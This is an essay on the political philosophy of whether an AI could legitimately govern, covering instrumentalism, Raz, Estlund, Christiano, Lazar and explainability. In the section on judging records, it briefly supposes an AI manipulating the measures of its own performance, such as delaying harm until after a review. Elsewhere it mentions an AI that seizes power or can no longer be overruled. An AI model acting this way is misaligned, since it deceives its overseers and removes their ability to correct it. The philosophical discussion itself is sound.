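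Hart and John Rawls developed one such theory, the principle of *fair play*. It holds that when people restrict their own freedom to keep a shared scheme going, those who benefit should do their part. Rawls added that the scheme must be just and that people must have accepted its benefits. A No voter who relies on public hospitals might therefore owe the AI's tax. But Hart held that people owe this to the others who cooperate, not to whoever makes the rules. The No voter would have the same obligation if a human finance ministry set the tax, so fair play could give people a reason to pay without giving the AI a right to set the rates.

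Flanigan's *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?* defends the view that people have content-independent reasons to obey the law because it is the law, and that these reasons sometimes amount to an obligation. If so, both Marta and the No voters might be obliged to pay once the AI's rates became law. Their obligation would come from the legal system and would be the same whether 60 per cent or 6 per cent of voters had backed the AI.

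Estlund, in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, challenges the assumption that people can always escape authority by refusing it. People have some moral obligations they never agreed to, such as helping someone in need. Consent obtained by force doesn't count, and Estlund argues that a refusal may not count either if it was wrong to refuse. On this view, the No voters might be under the AI's authority, but only if they had a duty to accept it. That would be hard to show while an elected government could set tax rates reasonably well.

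## Can good decisions alone make rule by AI legitimate?

Good decisions can give people a strong reason to follow an AI in a narrow task whose results anyone can check. They do much less to entitle an AI to make laws, because citizens disagree about which laws are good, and because knowing the best answer may not give anyone the right to impose it. The best case for rule by AI depends on the view that a right to rule requires only good results.

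### Instrumentalism

*Instrumentalism* is the view that a government's right to rule depends only on the consequences of its rule. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that democracy is legitimate when it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. On this view, if rule by AI became feasible and led to better consequences than democracy, the AI would be entitled to rule instead of an elected parliament.

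The case for rule by AI requires better consequences over time, so one good year would not prove it. Suppose an elected government produces benefits worth 100 a year and an AI produces 110, but at the start of each year the AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing permanently and producing nothing from then on. The table shows the expected total benefits.

| Who governs | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
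|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| An AI that nobody can remove | 1,041 | 4,301 |
| An AI that voters replace with an elected government after one failed year | 1,085 | 5,352 |

The AI that nobody can remove governs better than the elected government in every year before it fails, but it does worst over the full 50 years. An instrumentalist, who judges governments only by their results, could therefore want human control purely as insurance against such a failure.

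### The normal justification thesis

Raz also connects authority with results, but assesses authority separately for each person. According to his *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by using their own judgement.

*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz, 2003) illustrates the thesis with a doctor, Eboo, and two patients. Andy knows nothing about medicine and is more likely to take the right drug if he follows Eboo's orders, so Eboo has authority over him in this matter. Dave is also a doctor, and Eboo has no authority over him if he would choose at least as well by himself. But Eboo does have authority over Dave if Dave's feelings about his own illness would make him choose less well than he would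 by following Eboo's orders.

Suppose an AI orders people to leave a valley before a flood and tells each household which road to take. In past floods, 98 per cent of the roads it chose were safe, compared with 90 per cent of those that officials chose and 75 per cent of those that households chose for themselves. The thesis applies strongly here because everyone wants to escape, anyone can see afterwards which roads flooded, and few people could do as well alone. The AI can also spread the cars across several roads, which no household could do even with a perfect forecast.

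The thesis compares the AI with the household's own judgement. The officials also do better than the household would alone, so they pass the test too. The AI's better record gives people a reason to follow it when its orders conflict with the officials', but doesn't by itself give the AI authority.

The AI's authority would also vary by person and subject. A hydrologist who picks a safe road 99 per cent of the time doesn't need the AI's forecasts, though she may still have to follow its orders to avoid causing a traffic jam. A good record on floods would give the AI no authority over schools.

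Raz adds that an authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the decision right is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI might be better than people at predicting whom they would be happy to marry, but that wouldn't entitle it to arrange their marriages. If citizens have a similar interest in choosing their society's aims, the AI would lack authority over those aims however wisely it chose them. Raz thought that even a democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to make sound decisions. Hershovitz objects that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

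People can apply the thesis without understanding an authority's reasoning, but they have to judge its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this becomes harder as an AI's abilities outgrow those of the people it governs. Its decisions may change society so much that nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise. It may also foresee how people will measure its performance and influence those measures. For example, a tax AI could delay a harmful effect until after its five-year review. Central banks already pose a milder version of this problem, because they change the economies by which people judge them. The thesis is therefore easiest to apply to an AI that is somewhat better than humans at one task. People would have more trouble finding out whether an AI far better at everything deserved more trust, even if it did.

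### "What makes you boss?"

Rule by the people who know most has its own name, *epistocracy*. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument for it that David Estlund attacks:

1. Political decisions can be better or worse by a standard that doesn't depend on how anyone made them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet that standard.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the power.
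4. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate under epistocracy.

The argument works equally well with an AI in place of the experts. Estlund disputes the third step. Even if an expert is right, Estlund asks, "What makes you boss?" Eboo may know which drug Andy needs, but that doesn't entitle Eboo to make Andy take it.

Raz and Estlund partly answer different questions. Andy may be wrong to ignore Eboo's orders even if Eboo has no right to enforce them. But governments enforce their decisions, so a tax AI that fined people would need both a good record and an answer to Estlund. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about COMPAS, a secret program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. As Rost explains, the court allowed the program to inform a judge's sentence but not to determine it.

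Estlund thinks a justification for ruling people must be one that all reasonable people could accept, in terms they can understand. People can reasonably suspect a class of experts of hidden bias. They might have the same suspicion about an AI or the company that trained it.

Defenders of epistocracy can ask Estlund's question about democracy too: what makes an ignorant majority boss? The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting who takes part in politics. He needs to claim only that people have a right not to live under incompetent decisions, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. Similarly, a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence without saying that a particular expert should have decided the case.

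This is a good reply to anyone who thinks majority rule needs no justification, but it does little to justify rule by an AI. The AI's supporters would have to show that parliament is incompetent, not just less competent than the AI. Even then, a better-informed parliament or a board of experts might be competent enough. The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that any group of humans could have the knowledge and virtue to rule as guardians over everyone else. An AI might one day have the knowledge, so opponents of AI rule can't base their case on human ignorance.

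### Public equality

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a majority has authority because giving everyone an equal vote on the laws lets them all see that they are being treated as equals, even those who lose. This matters, on his view, because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to favour their own interests. Each person therefore has an interest in being able to see that others are treating them as an equal, as well as in being treated as one.

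Suppose an AI divides a road budget between two towns in exactly the right proportions, but residents of one town think the AI has cheated them and have no way to check. On Christiano's view, the division is still defective.

Christiano takes results into account. In his view, officials and courts have authority mainly because they carry out the legislature's aims, so an AI that assessed tax bills accurately could have the same kind of authority. But an AI that set tax rates would take over the decisions for which equal votes matter most.

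### Who decides what counts as a good decision?

Both Brennan's argument and instrumentalism need a standard for judging decisions. Suppose that over five years, average income grew by 3 per cent under a tax AI but the income of the poorest fifth did not grow. Under a comparable human government, both grew by 2 per cent. To decide which did better, a researcher might give weight w to the growth of the poorest fifth's income and 1 − w to the growth of average income. The AI scores 3(1 − w) and the government scores 2, so the AI does better only if w is less than a third. Calling the AI "demonstrably better" therefore requires choosing a value for w, and that choice is much of what citizens were arguing about.

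König and Wenzelburger (2020), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, argue that democratic politics has no "ground truth", meaning known right answers that a machine can learn from. They think algorithms can help where aims are clear and stable and similar decisions come up often. Setting a society's goals meets neither condition. Even an aim nearly everyone shares can conflict with others, as when predictive policing reduces crime but restricts civil liberties.

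The problem therefore affects some parts of tax policy much more than others:

| Task | What a good result would be | How far a record can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting next year's revenue | A forecast close to the actual sum | Almost completely |
| Assessing individual bills | The amount the law requires | Mostly, though some laws are ambiguous |
| Choosing whom to audit | More unpaid tax recovered, without harassing honest people | Partly, because people weigh these aims differently |
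| Raising a fixed sum with the least harm to jobs | Fewer jobs lost | Partly, because it matters who loses them and when |
| Deciding how much the rich should pay | People disagree | Hardly at all |

An instrumentalist can reply that people's disagreement doesn't rule out a correct value of w, which the AI might know. But the AI's record couldn't prove this to someone who favored a different value, because that person would judge the record differently. On Arneson's view, the AI could then be legitimate even if citizens had no agreed way to tell. Christiano holds that a government fails if people can't see that it treats them equally, even when it does.

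People can agree on which government's record is better if one is better by every standard they hold. If the poorest fifth's income had grown by 2.5 per cent under the AI, the AI's record would have been better at any value of w. But people also care about liberty, the environment and their own region, and each additional standard makes it less likely that one government will be best on all of them.

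Another solution is for parliament to choose w and for the AI to find the rates that produce the highest score. This would suit Irena, who wants accurate decisions. The AI's record would be evidence of how well it served parliament, but its right to set the rates would come partly from an election. Parliament would also have to oversee the details because, as König and Wenzelburger point out, even with a clear objective, somebody must decide exactly what a system should optimise and how to measure its performance.

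### Would a more explainable AI be legitimate?

Several arguments against AI rule concern how AI reaches decisions. Danaher uses *algocracy* more broadly than Lechterman does, covering systems that humans still supervise but in which algorithms organise the information and limit how people can take part. According to Danaher, people must be able to participate in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and growing reliance on algorithms threatens both.

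Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores goods wherever there is space. Workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks such a rough understanding is not enough when a government uses its power to coerce people. Taxpayers, for example, should be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to look for tax evaders. Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which may catch more evaders and be less biased than officials. People have to weigh these benefits against the loss of participation and understanding.

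Making AI more explainable would address only part of this argument. It could help people understand decisions if the explanations made sense to ordinary citizens and not just to programmers. But someone who understood every factor in an audit program would still have no say in choosing those factors.

Other critics ask whether an AI's decisions rest on the right kind of reasons. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, connects the justifications people are owed for automated decisions with *public reason*, the ideal that those in power should justify their actions on grounds all citizens can accept. On one account of this ideal, a public decision must rest on reasons that concern the individual case and fit the aims of the law, and citizens must have access to those reasons. Machine learning can fail the first requirement because it classifies people by their similarity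 to others. For example, the police may fine a motorist for speeding, but not for driving a model of sports car whose owners often speed.

Explaining this fine would make the problem clearer but wouldn't solve it. England's exam algorithm had a similar fault, since it judged students partly by their predecessors. An appeal to a human who considers the individual case could help, along with a public decision, for public reasons, to use the algorithm. That might be enough for an AI that assesses benefit claims, but not for one that writes the law, because the person hearing the appeal would have to apply the AI's own rules.

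Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that competence does not give anyone a right to exercise power. Except when the stakes are overwhelming, those in power also need authorisation from the people they govern, usually through a democratic process, and must respect limits that those people can enforce. Citizens can check both only if the powerful can explain their decisions. The powerful therefore owe explanations mainly to the political community, not just to the person affected by a decision.

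Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 1,000 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the passer-by can't tell whether the order is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works, even if doctors can't explain it, over a less effective one that they can. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctors and patients share. Governments that use algorithms often lack all of these. Lazar adds that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. The flood AI is closer to the medical case because people can check its routes and everyone wants the same thing. Its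 secrecy would therefore matter less than a tax AI's.

Lazar believes that the explanations citizens need are already technically possible. An explainable AI could therefore meet the theory's requirement for explanations, but these only show whether an authority is authorised. An AI that seized power would still have no right to rule, even if it explained each decision perfectly.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opaque government is illegitimate only because it leads rulers to violate their obligations and the public's rights. Algorithms don't seem to have obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards that philosophers developed for human rulers apply to them with less force. If this is right, making AI more explainable wouldn't address the real problem. The paper concludes that opponents of AI rule need new arguments, but it doesn't defend AI rule.

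This reply works less well while humans remain in control. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define the question of legitimacy as why those who control automated systems are entitled to make the decisions. Ministers who would owe the public an explanation for a tax rise still owe it if they hand the decision to a machine, because the machine has no duties. Leaving ministers with only formal control doesn't help either. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) warns that officials who rely on AI may keep their formal authority but not understand enough to use it meaningfully.

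Rost distinguishes two reasons people might not understand an AI. Its reasoning may be *opaque*, because researchers lack the tools to examine it, or *incomprehensible*, because human minds couldn't follow it even with full access. Better tools could solve opacity, but Rost expects a superintelligent ruler to be incomprehensible, since its advantage would come from thinking in ways humans can't.

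Rost also applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of *domination*. People are dominated, and so not fully free, if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A kind and perfectly transparent AI would still dominate people who could no longer overrule it. Its explanations might show them they had no need to resist, but they would still depend on its goodwill.

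### What does public support add?

For an instrumentalist, public support doesn't itself make an AI legitimate. Support can improve the results, for example because a popular government needs less force to collect taxes, and it can be evidence that the results are good. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses a similar argument for letting the public decide which values an AI should follow. Under certain assumptions, a large group can be better than individuals at finding the right answer, but supporters of the argument have to show that those assumptions hold.

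Suppose 1,001 voters judge whether an AI would govern better than parliament, and each has a 52 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time, but if each voter's chance falls to 48 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 90 per cent of the time. Participants in He and colleagues' experiments tended to assume that the AI shared their own views. Voters who all make this assumption are not judging independently, so their support before the AI has governed is weak evidence that it would govern better. Support from people who have lived under its decisions for ten years would be stronger evidence, especially if many of them had lost money.

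Under the normal justification thesis, the AI's authority over the people in the valley doesn't depend on whether they like it. Support matters only indirectly, for example if the AI can't keep the roads clear unless most drivers follow its orders. Estlund's test requires that a justification for AI rule be acceptable to all reasonable people. Support from 80 per cent would not be enough if the other 20 per cent had reasonable objections, but unreasonable opposition wouldn't count against the AI.

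Lazar holds that AI rule normally needs the public's authorisation, but that the AI must also use its power properly and for justified ends. Like consent, authorisation must be informed and open to withdrawal, so an opinion poll about an unspecified AI can't provide it. Christiano's theory also requires a democratic decision for lawmaking, but a majority that voted to abolish elections would give away other people's equal say as well as its own.

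*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation among relative equals. It warns that this condition would no longer be met if people thought an AI was superintelligent, because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement. On this view, a 90 per cent vote for permanent AI rule would give the AI less legitimacy than a 55 per cent vote for a four-year term, provided people still felt able to vote it out at the end.
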